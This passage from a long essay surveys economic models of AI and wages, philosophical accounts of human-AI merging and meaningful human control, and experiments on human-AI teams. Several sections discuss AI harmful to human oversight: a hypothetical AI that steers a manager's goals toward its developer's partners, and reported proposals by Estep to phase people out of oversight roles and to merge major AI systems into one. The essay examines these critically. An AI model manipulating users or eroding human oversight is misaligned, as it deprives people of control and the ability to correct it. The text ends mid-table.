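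If every worker already has the rare skill, AI gives nobody new access to the job. Adopting it would cut each worker's output from 1 to 0.84, which is Brynjolfsson's trap. A firm and its workers would be better off together without the AI, but the firm can still threaten to use it. The firm could pay someone 0.6 to work with the AI and keep 0.24, so it has no reason to pay a skilled worker more than 0.76, even if it never buys the system. Surveys of how many firms use AI would not show this loss of bargaining power.

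Agrawal and colleagues also point out that augmentation can increase inequality. Computers and the internet were augmentation by the usual definition, because they did things no person could do. But they raised the productivity of highly educated people most, and computers displaced many bookkeepers, clerks and factory workers.

Their optimistic result depends on AI leaving the common task to people. If cars drive themselves as well as navigate, Uber drivers lose their work too. The result also depends on workers receiving the gains, and Agrawal and colleagues admit that AI companies might have enough market power to keep those gains for themselves. Uber's growth only partly supports the model, because having more drivers doesn't prove that drivers as a group earn more. If total pay regularly fell in industries where AI took over a rare skill, the model would be a poor guide to those industries.

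### Wages when machines can do more complex tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens as machines take over more kinds of work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task a person can. Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. This level rises steadily.

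If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it. A person's work is then worth only as much as the same work done by a machine, and wages collapse to that level. If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people. Wages can then rise forever, because the economy needs every task and cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable.

However, wages can collapse even while many tasks still require people. In the model, this happens once the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds

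K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the amount of labour. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with K = 4.6 and L = 1, which puts the threshold at 82%. Beyond that point, too many people compete for the remaining 18% of tasks. Some have to do work that machines can do equally well, and competition pulls everyone's pay down to what a machine earns. With these starting values, the wage would fall from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a loss of 64%.

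Saving has the opposite effect, because it adds machines and so leaves fewer people per machine. The outcome depends on whether automation outpaces investment. Under Korinek and Suh's standard settings, wages eventually collapse if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, even if there is no upper limit on how complex tasks can be. Wages grow fastest at half that rate. The table shows their four main scenarios.

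| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | no upper limit | 1% of remaining tasks a year | rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | upper limit | complete in 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | upper limit | complete in 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many easier tasks and an endless supply of harder ones | fast at first, then slow | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

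The dates are assumptions. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), an overview of the same scenarios, notes that the 20 years match the upper end of a forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start holding automation back after year 14. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of what it could have produced. Reserving the work of judges and lawmakers would also directly preserve some collective human influence. But the wages would depend on a law that sacrificed more output every year, and on people keeping enough political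 power to defend it.

In two extensions of the model, people's pay does not track their importance to the economy. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the machine's return even when complexity has no limit. If AI also automates research, rapid progress can raise wages again after a collapse, while labour's share of total income declines. People would then grow richer while the economy needed them less, which Kulveit and colleagues would call relative disempowerment.

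The blogger Nottingham notes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is inspired by the baseline AGI scenario. Nottingham had hoped that augmentation would let people take on ever more complex tasks and so move the economy towards the first scenario. But Korinek and Suh assume that automation advances at a fixed pace regardless of wages, when in reality highly paid human tasks are attractive targets for AI developers. Nottingham credits this objection to the economist Phil Trammell and concludes that the human share of income could fall even if task complexity has no limit.

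Korinek and Suh treat new jobs as new combinations of old tasks. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, combines defining a goal, writing, reading and judging, all of which people did long before chatbots. In this model, closer integration with AI would therefore help wages only if it gave people abilities that machines lacked. The assumption that human tasks have a maximum complexity is hard to refute, because nobody can observe the most complex task in advance. It is easier to test the mechanism behind the collapse in wages, which requires displaced workers to compete for the remaining human tasks and would fail if most of them couldn't do those tasks. Korinek and Suh consider this possibility in another extension, where a shrinking group of highly skilled people earns more and more while everyone else earns only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

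### Checking as scarce labour

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, look for the scarce human task in checking what AI produces. They expect the cost of doing work with AI to fall with cheaper computing and more data. The cost of checking that work falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience. They write this cost as

c_H = w × t / S

where *w* is the expert's pay, *t* is how long it takes for the truth about the result to emerge, and *S* is her experience. A programmer learns almost immediately that a program won't run, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth buying. Experience helps an expert foresee problems sooner, though it also makes her more expensive. If she has twice the experience of a colleague and three times the pay, her checks cost 50% more.

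In Catalini and colleagues' model, using AI is safe when it costs less than a person and someone can check the result for less than the firm is willing to spend. When AI is cheap but checking costs too much, they expect many firms to use it unchecked. The firm keeps the savings, while customers and the public bear much of the risk. A second AI system might check the work, but it could easily share the first system's blind spots.

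The supply of human checkers may also shrink. A junior accountant learns what a suspicious expense looks like by sorting thousands of ordinary ones. If AI does the sorting, her firm saves money now but trains fewer people who could check the AI later. In the model, new expertise requires both education and practice, so classroom teaching alone produces none. If existing expertise then declined by 5% a year, half would be gone in about fourteen years.

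Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They also describe a "codifier's curse" for senior staff, in which every correction an expert makes can become training data for a system that replaces her. The choices a Loom user makes can similarly become training data.

They cite 2025 research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automated work. This fits their account, but it doesn't show that the firms will later run short of experts. Records of software teams and experiments on skill are more direct evidence of whether review delays work and whether people who use AI learn less.

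The largest gap in the argument is that good checkers may be scarce without being well paid. A firm that can skip the check has little reason to offer them high pay. Their bargaining power depends on customers, insurers or courts making the firm pay for its mistakes. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and want strict liability for harm, along with simulated practice for juniors and tools that make AI's behaviour easier to inspect. Their theory would be in doubt if AI checkers proved as reliable as human experts, or if the pay of experienced checkers fell while firms bore the full cost of errors and used ever more AI.

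### What ten hours of direction must add

Checking and directing take time, and an automated competitor does not have to spend it. Take a project that would occupy a person for 100 hours, and an AI that can do any part of it 100 times faster. If a person keeps 10 hours of direction for herself, the project takes

10 + 90/100 = 10.9 hours

A fully automated rival needs only 100/100 = 1 hour. Human work accounts for 92% of the directed team's time.

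The directed team can still survive if its result is better. A client who needs accounts once a year may not care whether they take one hour or eleven. Let *w* be the person's hourly pay, *d* the cost to the client of each hour's delay, and *a* the hourly cost of running the AI. The human hours must then add at least

10w + 9.9d − 0.1a

The last term is there because the person saves the AI six minutes of work. It is usually small enough to ignore.

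Now suppose a client wants a company's books reviewed before buying the company. The accountant costs $60 an hour, and each hour of delay costs $40, so her ten hours must add $996 in value. If a wrong review would cost the client $10,000, she is worth hiring if she cuts the risk of error by ten percentage points, for example from 20% to 10%. If a wrong review would cost only $500, she isn't worth hiring even if she prevents every error. And if other buyers are competing for the company and each hour of delay costs $1,000, she would have to add $10,500, which is more than the $10,000 loss she could prevent.

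The automated rival is also fast enough to do the review ten times in 10.9 hours. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But it would still have to recognise a correct review, and it might miss the same fraud every time. So the accountant is most valuable where AI repeats the same mistake or can't tell its good work from its bad.

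Being better than AI at part of the job may not be enough. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) splits each skill into deciding what to do and carrying it out. It shows that combining a good decision-maker with a good executor can greatly improve the chance of success, and that small changes in ability can cause sudden jumps in that chance.

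This could make a person unnecessary in, for example, a job that succeeds if the error rates for deciding and carrying out average at most 10%. The accountant's error rates are 10% for deciding and 30% for carrying out, while the AI's are 30% and 5%. Each fails alone, with averages of 20% and 17.5%, but if the accountant decides and the AI carries out, they average 7.5% and succeed. If the AI's error rate for deciding then falls to 14%, it averages 9.5% and succeeds alone. The accountant still makes better decisions, but they no longer change whether the job succeeds. A client who valued every further reduction in error would still have a reason to pay her. Celis and colleagues assume in their main results that errors on different parts of a job occur independently, and they study accuracy rather than wages or speed.

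Competition would probably shorten her ten hours before it eliminated them. If one hour of direction prevented most of the costly errors, a firm that kept only that hour would finish in 1.99 hours. She could also direct one project while AI worked on others, but she would still complete only one every ten hours if each needed that much of her time. By cutting her hours, a firm could keep a person in charge of every project while leaving her far fewer decisions.

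### How the price of AI caps wages

A person who adds a lot of value may still be unable to charge much for it. Suppose the accountant's direction adds $2,000 to a project, while an AI system's direction would add $1,700 and cost $50. The employer would gain $1,650 by using the AI, so it will pay her at most $350 for her ten hours, or $35 an hour. Her maximum pay equals the AI's $50 price plus the extra $300 that her direction adds. If the AI became as good as she is, her maximum would fall to $5 an hour, and it would fall further as the price of AI fell.

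Economists disagree about how low this cap would be. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages collapse to the return on a machine. Catalini and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo in which pay approaches the cost of the computing needed to replace a person's skill. In his model, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, but labour's share of the economy still shrinks towards zero.

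A common argument is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, a principle economists use to explain trade. A country can gain by importing goods it could make more efficiently itself, because its workers produce more value by making other things. Likewise, AI could be better than people at everything and still leave some work to them, as long as AI capacity is limited.

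For example, an AI system might reconcile 100 accounts or interview 20 clients in an hour, while an accountant could reconcile only one account or interview one client. The AI could reconcile five accounts in the time it takes to conduct one interview, but the accountant could reconcile only one. She should therefore do the interviews, and the AI should reconcile the accounts.

This shows that her work has some value, but not that it pays enough to live on. An hour of her work saves the AI three minutes. If an hour of the AI's time costs $600, her hour is worth up to $30. If it costs $20, her hour is worth up to $1, which might not justify giving her a desk. The same problem appears in Korinek and Suh's model, where everyone still has a job after wages collapse, but only because the model has no minimum wage or hiring costs that would make employers turn people away.

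The argument from comparative advantage is stronger while AI remains scarce. In another version of Korinek and Suh's model, machines suddenly become able to do many new tasks before anyone has built the necessary computers. People continue to do some of those tasks, and their wages fall gradually as more computers arrive. Wages recover somewhat once computers have taken over all the new tasks and everyone has moved to the remaining human work. A long shortage of chips or electricity could therefore protect wages for years. If the price of AI work kept falling towards the cost of hardware and power, comparative advantage would offer little protection.

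Trade also gives a reason to be cautious about promises to share the gains. Brynjolfsson recalls that economists promised compensation for workers who lost their jobs to imports, but that those who gained from trade went back on the bargain once they had become more powerful.

Workers can have collective power even when their wages are low, because a wage reflects what the employer would lose if one person left. Korinek and Suh's equations can also show what would happen if many people stopped working at once. With their starting amounts of capital and labour, wages have already collapsed by the time machines can do 90% of tasks. At that point, output would fall by about 9% if half of all workers went on strike, and by 85% if 99% did, because hardly anyone would be left to do the tasks that machines cannot. Once machines could do everything, a strike by the entire workforce would reduce output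 by only 18%, or by about 2% if there were ten times as much capital.

People could therefore keep the power to stop the economy for some time after losing their individual bargaining power, but only if nearly all of them acted together. In the 90% case, an employer or government that kept one worker in ten loyal could maintain almost two-thirds of output.

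## Whether a combined human-AI system acts as a human agent

A combination of person and AI preserves the person's agency only if it acts on her direction. Contributing to the result is not enough. A courier who delivers a contract contributes to the deal without deciding its terms. Similarly, a person could improve what AI systems produce, and earn a wage for it, while the result hardly depended on what she wanted.

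Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a combined human-AI system to act as a human agent. Some ask whether a machine can become part of a person's mind. Others ask whether the person controls the machine, whether she endorses its goals, or whether she would survive being joined to it.

One case can show where these accounts differ. A manager buys fruit and vegetables for a chain of supermarkets, and her AI agents make 200 decisions a day about suppliers, quantities and prices. She could work with them in any of these ways:

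- **Sampling:** She sets the goals, such as wasting less than 3% of the stock and paying small farms on time, and checks 20 decisions a day.
- **Unread approval:** She sets the same goals but approves all 200 decisions without reading them.
- **Adopted goals:** She checks 20 decisions a day, but the AI proposes the goals and she accepts them.

Unread approval need not be laziness. If she spent a full eight-hour day on nothing else, she would have 2.4 minutes for each decision.

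### When a tool becomes part of a mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998) gave the most generous account of merging in *The extended mind*, arguing that thinking can take place partly outside the head. They began with the game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so turning it on the screen is part of how they work that out. If a neural implant turned the shape instead, most people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

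Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who also wants to go, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address, because the information plays the same role for both of them.

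Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because it has features that not every book or website has. He rarely acts without it when it's relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically accepts what he reads, and each entry is there because he consciously accepted it earlier. Clark and Chalmers considered the first three features crucial but were unsure about the fourth. They allowed that other people could serve the same function as the notebook, so someone's beliefs might lie partly in her secretary or accountant. If an accountant can extend a client's mind, an AI agent presumably could too.

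By these standards, approving decisions without reading them looks more like an extended mind than sampling them does, because the manager accepts them automatically. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to preserve agency by merging with AI, because the trust that would make an AI part of her mind would also stop her from noticing its mistakes. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street, so he believes it is there and walks to the wrong place. If the manager's agents wrongly concluded that a farm was unreliable, the same reasoning would make that her own false belief.

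The disputed fourth feature, earlier acceptance, matters more for AI than for a notebook. Otto wrote his entries himself, but the agents reach conclusions that the manager has never considered. If a belief requires earlier acceptance, most of these conclusions are not her beliefs when they first reach her. If it doesn't, she could have hundreds of beliefs about farms she has never heard of.

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that being connected to a mind does not make something part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat expands when the room warms, and its expansion changes the room's temperature, but only the strip expands. They think Clark and Chalmers wrongly infer from Otto's connection to his notebook that it is part of his mind. They also argue that the words in the notebook have meaning only because people agreed on what they mean, whereas thoughts need no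 such agreement.

Clark answered that nobody claims the notebook thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of something that does. He added that ordinary thinking sometimes uses conventional symbols, as when someone pictures a Venn diagram. His reply handles the thermostat example, because the argument about Otto depends on what the notebook does for him, not on mere contact. But the notebook may not do everything that a memory does. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a more cautious view, embedded cognition, whose supporters agree that people rely heavily on tools but deny that the tools are literally parts of their minds.

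The manager can leave this dispute unresolved. Her agents could pursue a policy she dislikes whether or not they are part of her mind, just as people have compulsions they can't control. So a process can be part of someone's mind without following that person's direction.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark still treats thinking with tools as natural to humans, but he asks people to learn when to trust generative AI and when to doubt it. This differs considerably from Otto's automatic acceptance of what is in his notebook.

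### Who extends whom

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) considered the question from the machine's side in *ChatGPT, extended*. They built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a database of 58 of his publications. When a user asks a question, a separate app finds relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The database seems to do for the model what Otto's notebook does for Otto.

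However, Otto opens his notebook because he wants to get to the museum, whereas Digital Andy's model doesn't retrieve the passages itself. The app fetches them, calls the model and receives its answer. It is therefore at least as reasonable to say that the app uses the model as to say that the model uses the database. Smart and colleagues attribute this conclusion to the lead author because the three did not all agree on how much it matters.

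When the manager samples, she starts the work and the results come back to her. If an AI system instead planned the purchasing and called on her whenever it needed a signature, she might be extending the AI rather than the other way round. Clark holds that the living organism remains the core of an extended mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this view by describing "human-extended machine cognition", in which the human is the added part.

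Who starts a process is only weak evidence of who directs it. A fire alarm starts a fire crew's work, but the crew decides how to fight the fire. Who decides the purpose of the work matters more, and with generative AI this can be unclear even to the person involved. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for a process between carrying out one's own intention and extending one's thinking with an outside tool. An AI suggestion can reach someone while she is still forming her intention, so she may not have a finished plan for the machine to extend. This describes the manager with adopted goals better than the comparison to Otto's notebook does.

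### Control without doing the work

Another group of philosophers asks only whether people control the system, regardless of where its mind is located. Their account grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics feared a "responsibility gap", in which a weapon killed someone unlawfully and nobody could fairly be held responsible. Putting a person in the process would not necessarily close that gap, because the person might decide nothing, like a soldier who fires each shot by pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

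Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions that a system must meet. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a flood delays deliveries from a small farm. If the manager would see the flood as a reason not to cut the farm's orders, her agents should not cut them, even if she never hears about the flood.

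The other condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must also be able to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly blame her for its actions.

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven based this on "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, a person guides an action if it comes from a process of her own that would have responded to a good reason to act differently. If this idea is extended from one person's mind to a system of people and machines, people can have control without constantly supervising the machines.

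Sampling can meet both conditions, but it controls repeated faults much better than isolated ones. Suppose 10 of the day's 200 decisions share the same fault. If the manager checks 20 at random and always recognises the fault, she has about a 66% chance of finding it that day, and over 99% if it recurs through a five-day week. If she recognises it only half the time, her chance on the first day falls to about 40%. If only one decision is bad, she has just a 10% chance of finding it even if she never misses a fault, so she controls the agents' general policy but not each purchase.

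This may be enough when mistakes are easy to correct. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) recommend delegating more when people can easily inspect the results, errors are reversible and the stakes are limited. The manager could leave the daily lettuce order to her agents but decide herself whether to drop a farm that sells to nobody else.

If the manager approves without reading, the agents may still respond to her reasons if their designers designed them well. Tracing also remains possible, because a designer may understand the system and accept responsibility for it. The purchasing could therefore be under meaningful human control even though the manager controls almost nothing. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven require some person to be answerable, which is reasonable for preventing responsibility gaps but doesn't protect any particular worker's agency.

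Wu and colleagues' recommendations come closer to protecting her. They say that people in control need competence, time, information and authority, and should be able to carry on when the AI is unavailable. Otherwise their approval becomes a formality. They add that competence has to be maintained, so employers must give people enough real review work, including practice with AI failures. Their paper, which came out of a workshop, illustrates the recommendations with the design of a survey but does not test them in a workplace.

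Neither condition settles whether the combined system acts as a human agent when the person has adopted her goals from the AI. If the AI persuaded the manager to care about cost above all else, its agents would respond perfectly to her reasons, but those reasons would have come from the AI.

### Standing behind a goal

In a 1971 essay, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. For Frankfurt, a desire that moves someone to act is fully her own when she wants it to move her. Two drug addicts may act on the same craving, but if one wishes he did not want the drug and the other is glad to want it, only the second addict's craving is fully his own.

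A goal that a manager adopts from an AI can be her own. Most people get their goals from parents, teachers and employers, and we still regard those goals as theirs. If the AI proposes giving small farms longer contracts, and she thinks it over and wants to pursue that goal, it becomes hers.

The case is harder to judge when the manager approves decisions without reading them. She may fully stand behind her goals and her decision to delegate, but she has no attitude towards a particular decision to drop a farm, because she doesn't know about it. Whether her endorsement of this way of working covers its results depends on whether she would accept them if she saw them.

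One difficulty for Frankfurt's view is that someone who is at odds with her desires might also be at odds with her desires about them. The philosopher Gary Watson asked why the higher desire should represent the person any more than the lower one does. Frankfurt later answered that the person must be wholehearted, with no remaining conflict about where she stands.

Manipulation is a more serious difficulty for AI. Suppose the AI offers the manager three goals, all chosen because they would send business to its developer's partners. She picks one and pursues it wholeheartedly. Frankfurt accepted that how a person came to identify with a desire doesn't matter, so the goal would be hers. For the philosopher John Christman, a desire isn't a person's own if she would have resisted the process that produced it, had she paid attention to that process. By his standard, the goal isn't the manager's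 if she would have objected to how the AI chose the options.

Christman's condition fits the worry about adopted goals better, because an AI that can change what people want could also produce their approval. Experiments can measure how often AI changes its users' views, but someone has to decide which changes undermine agency. Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, draws on philosophical work on manipulation to identify three ways a system can undermine it. The system can bypass a person's reasoning, deceive her, or put her under pressure that is hard to resist. His remedy, a design for AI in virtual and augmented reality, would make the AI's aims visible, adapt its help as the user's abilities change, and always let her contest or override it.

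Even an honest suggestion can narrow the choices someone considers. The manager might have thought of reducing imports if the AI had not shown her a list of other goals. She can refuse everything on the list, which protects her from a bad suggestion, but she may still not think of reducing imports.

### Whether merging ends the person

The manager and her agents are still separate, so she can walk away from them. Suppose instead that neural implants gradually took over her memory, calculations and eventually most of her decisions. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that such changes might replace the original person with someone else.

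Enhancement benefits a person only if she still exists afterwards. Many enthusiasts for merging think of a person as a pattern of memories, abilities and ways of thinking, which could continue in a different material. Schneider points out that this view counts against radical enhancement, because a large and fast enough change would end the pattern. The view also has trouble with copies. If a machine copied the manager's pattern while she stayed alive, two people would have that pattern, and they could not both be her. Something besides the pattern must then matter, perhaps the continuous existence of her brain. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether microchips could support consciousness if they replaced the parts of the brain responsible for it.

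One reply compares slow merging to ordinary aging. A woman of fifty has few of the memories and opinions she had at five, but each year of her life overlapped closely with the next. If that overlap preserves her, it could also preserve a person who merges slowly with AI. The British philosopher Derek Parfit went further and argued that psychological connection, which comes in degrees, is what matters in survival, rather than identity. On this view, there need not be a particular implant at which the manager dies, but a rapid change could still destroy much of what the manager had reason to care about.

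Other philosophers hold that a person is a living organism. On this view, a person would survive getting an implant unless the implant destroyed the organism, just as with a pacemaker. But her agency might not survive, because the organism could live on while the AI made every decision.

Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto is best seen as an extended system of body and notebook. On this view, a person could extend herself by adding AI, but she would lose part of herself if the company running it changed the software or ended her subscription. Clark and Chalmers recognise that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

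Piumsomboon uses Buddhist and Māori ideas to describe the self as continually shaped by relationships. That makes it less natural to look for a single boundary that merging with AI must not cross, but a person can still ask whether a change leaves her more or less able to act on her commitments.

Schneider's argument is weak against a brain implant that only lets a paralysed person move a cursor, but much stronger against one that replaces most of someone's memory and judgement. It would no longer be convincing if a well-supported theory of personal identity implied that a person could survive such changes. So far, people who recommend deep merging for their own survival are relying on a theory that many philosophers reject.

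In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) nevertheless recommends continued merging as protection against extinction and irrelevance. He regards large language models as an early stage of this merging because developers make them from human writing and they reflect human values and concepts. Future hybrids could represent one person or a whole group, and need not resemble biological humans.

This extends "merging" well beyond joining a living person to a machine. A library also consists of human thought, but its dead authors no longer control anything. A hybrid might carry on human ideas after people had lost all influence over it. Such a hybrid could be worthwhile for other reasons, but it would not preserve human agency.

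### Four tests of agency

The accounts differ on minds and persons, but together they suggest four things to check in a workplace. An employer could check each one without deciding whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

The first is the origin of the goals. The manager could write down her goals before seeing the AI's, then compare both lists with what she finally adopts. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend that people doing survey research draft the initial design themselves, because an AI's draft can anchor their thinking. If she adopts a suggestion, someone could later tell her how the AI produced it and ask whether she still accepts it. Changing her mind often would suggest that her agreement had meant little.

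To test her understanding, the employer could ask her to predict what the agents will do in new situations and explain why. It could also hide known mistakes among the decisions she reviews. Knowing when the model's decisions are likely to go wrong would be more important than knowing how the model works.

A veto works only if it comes in time and the system obeys it. Piumsomboon gives the example of an air traffic manager who reviews an AI's list of routing instructions and can reverse any instruction before the system sends it. A record showing that a person never overruled the AI is ambiguous, because the AI may have made no mistakes or the person may have missed them all. Planting mistakes for the person to catch can show which is true.

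The ability to leave is the hardest to judge. Whether the manager could switch to another AI system, hire people, or run a smaller operation without ruining the business is a fairer test than whether she could do all the work alone. If each purchase took her ten minutes, one day's work would take more than 33 hours, but managers of large human teams can't do all their staff's work either. Someone who depended on an implant to think would find leaving much harder.

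| Test | Sampling | Unread approval | Adopted goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of goals | She chose them | She chose them, perhaps long ago | Hers only if she examined them and could have refused |
| Understanding | Good if she finds hidden mistakes | Poor, and likely to get worse | Perhaps good for purchases but poor for the goals |
| Effective veto | Works on repeated faults, but misses most rare ones | Exists only on paper | Works on purchases, and on goals if she can think of alternatives |
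| Ability to leave | Depends on the available replacements | Harder, because she has lost track of her suppliers | Harder, because she must also set goals again |

Failing a test doesn't always matter. An airline passenger doesn't understand the aircraft and can't overrule the pilot, but she chose the destination and can refuse to fly next time. She has agency over the journey as a whole. The manager might likewise accept less control over lettuce prices if she kept control over which farms survive.

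### Individual direction and collective control

The manager would face some of the same limits if ten human buyers made the 200 decisions. She could not read everything, and they might persuade her to adopt new goals. But the decisions would still be human, because each buyer has his own judgement and values. If AI agents replaced the buyers and she kept the same control, her individual agency would be unchanged, but people collectively would decide less.

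Collective human agency can shrink even if no firm replaces anyone. Suppose people decide 20 of every 200 purchases at some companies and one of every 200 at others, with AI deciding the rest. The companies with more human input start with 90% of the market and grow by 5% a year. The others grow by 30% a year because they work faster and charge less. After 20 years, the first group is 2.65 times as large and its managers still decide one purchase in ten, but its market share has fallen to about 11%. Across the whole market, the share of purchasing decisions made by people has fallen from 9% to 1.6%.

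Customers in this example chose the companies that used less managerial control, although no manager gave up any. An employer who applied the four tests only to individual managers would therefore miss the change. Detecting it would also require measuring each kind of company's share of the economy.

Estep describes another way for agency to pass to AI without a rebellion. Companies already protect their AI systems, try to improve them, and obtain computers and energy for them, for the companies' own purposes. As companies delegate more of this work to AI, the systems themselves gain the capacity to pursue these aims. He cites Anthropic's report that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, while engineers mainly directed and reviewed the work.

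That figure, which the company reported itself, shows how much of the writing engineers have handed over, but it is much weaker evidence of who chose what to build. Estep's explanation would be less plausible if companies delegated technical work for years while people still made the important decisions and could reverse them.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues more directly that natural selection favours AI systems over humans. Estep sees some merit in this but doubts that AI development closely resembles biological evolution. Natural selection normally needs a regular supply of new variants, large populations, reproduction across generations and differences in survival, and he thinks these are absent or limited in AI. The supermarket example requires only that companies differ in how much people decide and that buyers prefer the results when people decide less, so no AI has to reproduce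 or want to survive.

Buyers might also prefer the opposite if human judgement prevented enough expensive mistakes. The danger for human agency is that some of the most valuable human input, such as caring whether a small farm survives, may add nothing that customers will pay for.

Leaving is also harder when everyone has to do it together. A company that gives up its AI agents may lose customers to companies that keep theirs. Estep adds that in the later stages, people might not want to shut down an AI that ran critical infrastructure. He would gradually remove people from particular oversight roles while keeping meaningful oversight of the whole system. He also suggests that merging the major AI systems into one coordinated system might be the most rational way to end destructive competition.

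A single system would remove competitive pressure, but people would have no other system to switch to, and the few who shaped it could gain power over everyone else. A narrower remedy would require every supermarket to have a person decide when to drop a supplier. No supermarket could then gain by skipping that decision, provided the rule covered all of them and inspectors could tell whether the person had made the decision or approved it without reading it.

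## Experiments on whether people improve what AI does alone

Suppose an accountant working alone finds 70% of the errors in a set of ledgers, an AI system finds 90%, and the two together find 85%. She does better with the AI, but her employer would find more errors, and save her salary, by using the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls her improvement "human augmentation" and reserves "synergy" for a joint result better than either the person or the AI achieves alone.

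People often mistake augmentation, in which a person does better with AI than without it, for synergy, in which the two together do better than either alone. If an accountant does better work with software, her employer has a good reason to give it to her, but no reason to keep her if the software does better without her. Only an experiment that measures the person alone, the AI alone and the two together can show whether she improves the result, and many experiments leave out the AI alone. Even if the software alone only matches the two together, that is a reason not to keep her, because her time costs money and slows the work.

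### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that included all three measurements. Few of them used generative AI. The paper compared tasks with different scoring systems using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

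Human-AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone. But teams scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Teams fell 0.27 short when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as in about 85% of the comparisons, but came out 0.19 ahead when people had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could have been chance, since it rested on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines ideas, which people may supply, with routine filling-in that AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the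 whole decision, and the person then settled on the final answer.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Teams scored 0.46 higher than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone where the AI was better. In the experiments where the AI was better, people still improved by 0.74 over their own unaided work. An employer who only compared staff with and without AI could therefore see large gains in jobs that the AI would do better alone.

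In October 2026, the same researchers published a similar analysis of generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*), drawing on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall shrank to 0.20 when the researchers left out experiments with unusual results.

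AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The shortfall comes from just 54 experiments, while the comparison with people alone uses 451. Results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Still, in two nearly separate sets of studies, on different kinds of AI, adding a person to a stronger AI did not usually improve its results.

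### How many errors a person must catch

A person who reviews an AI's answers can correct its mistakes, but she can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and she wrongly overrides 5% of those 900 correct answers. She introduces 45 errors, so she has to correct more than 45 of the AI's 100 errors to improve the overall result.

If the AI is right in 990 cases and she wrongly changes its correct answers at the same 5% rate, she adds 49 or 50 errors. The AI made only ten errors, so she makes the results worse even if she corrects all of them.

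In general, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and the person wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers, the share *c* of its errors that she corrects must satisfy

c > f × a / (1 − a)

The table shows how quickly this requirement rises as AI improves.

| AI accuracy | Needed if she wrongly overrides 5% | Needed if she wrongly overrides 1% |
|---|---|---|
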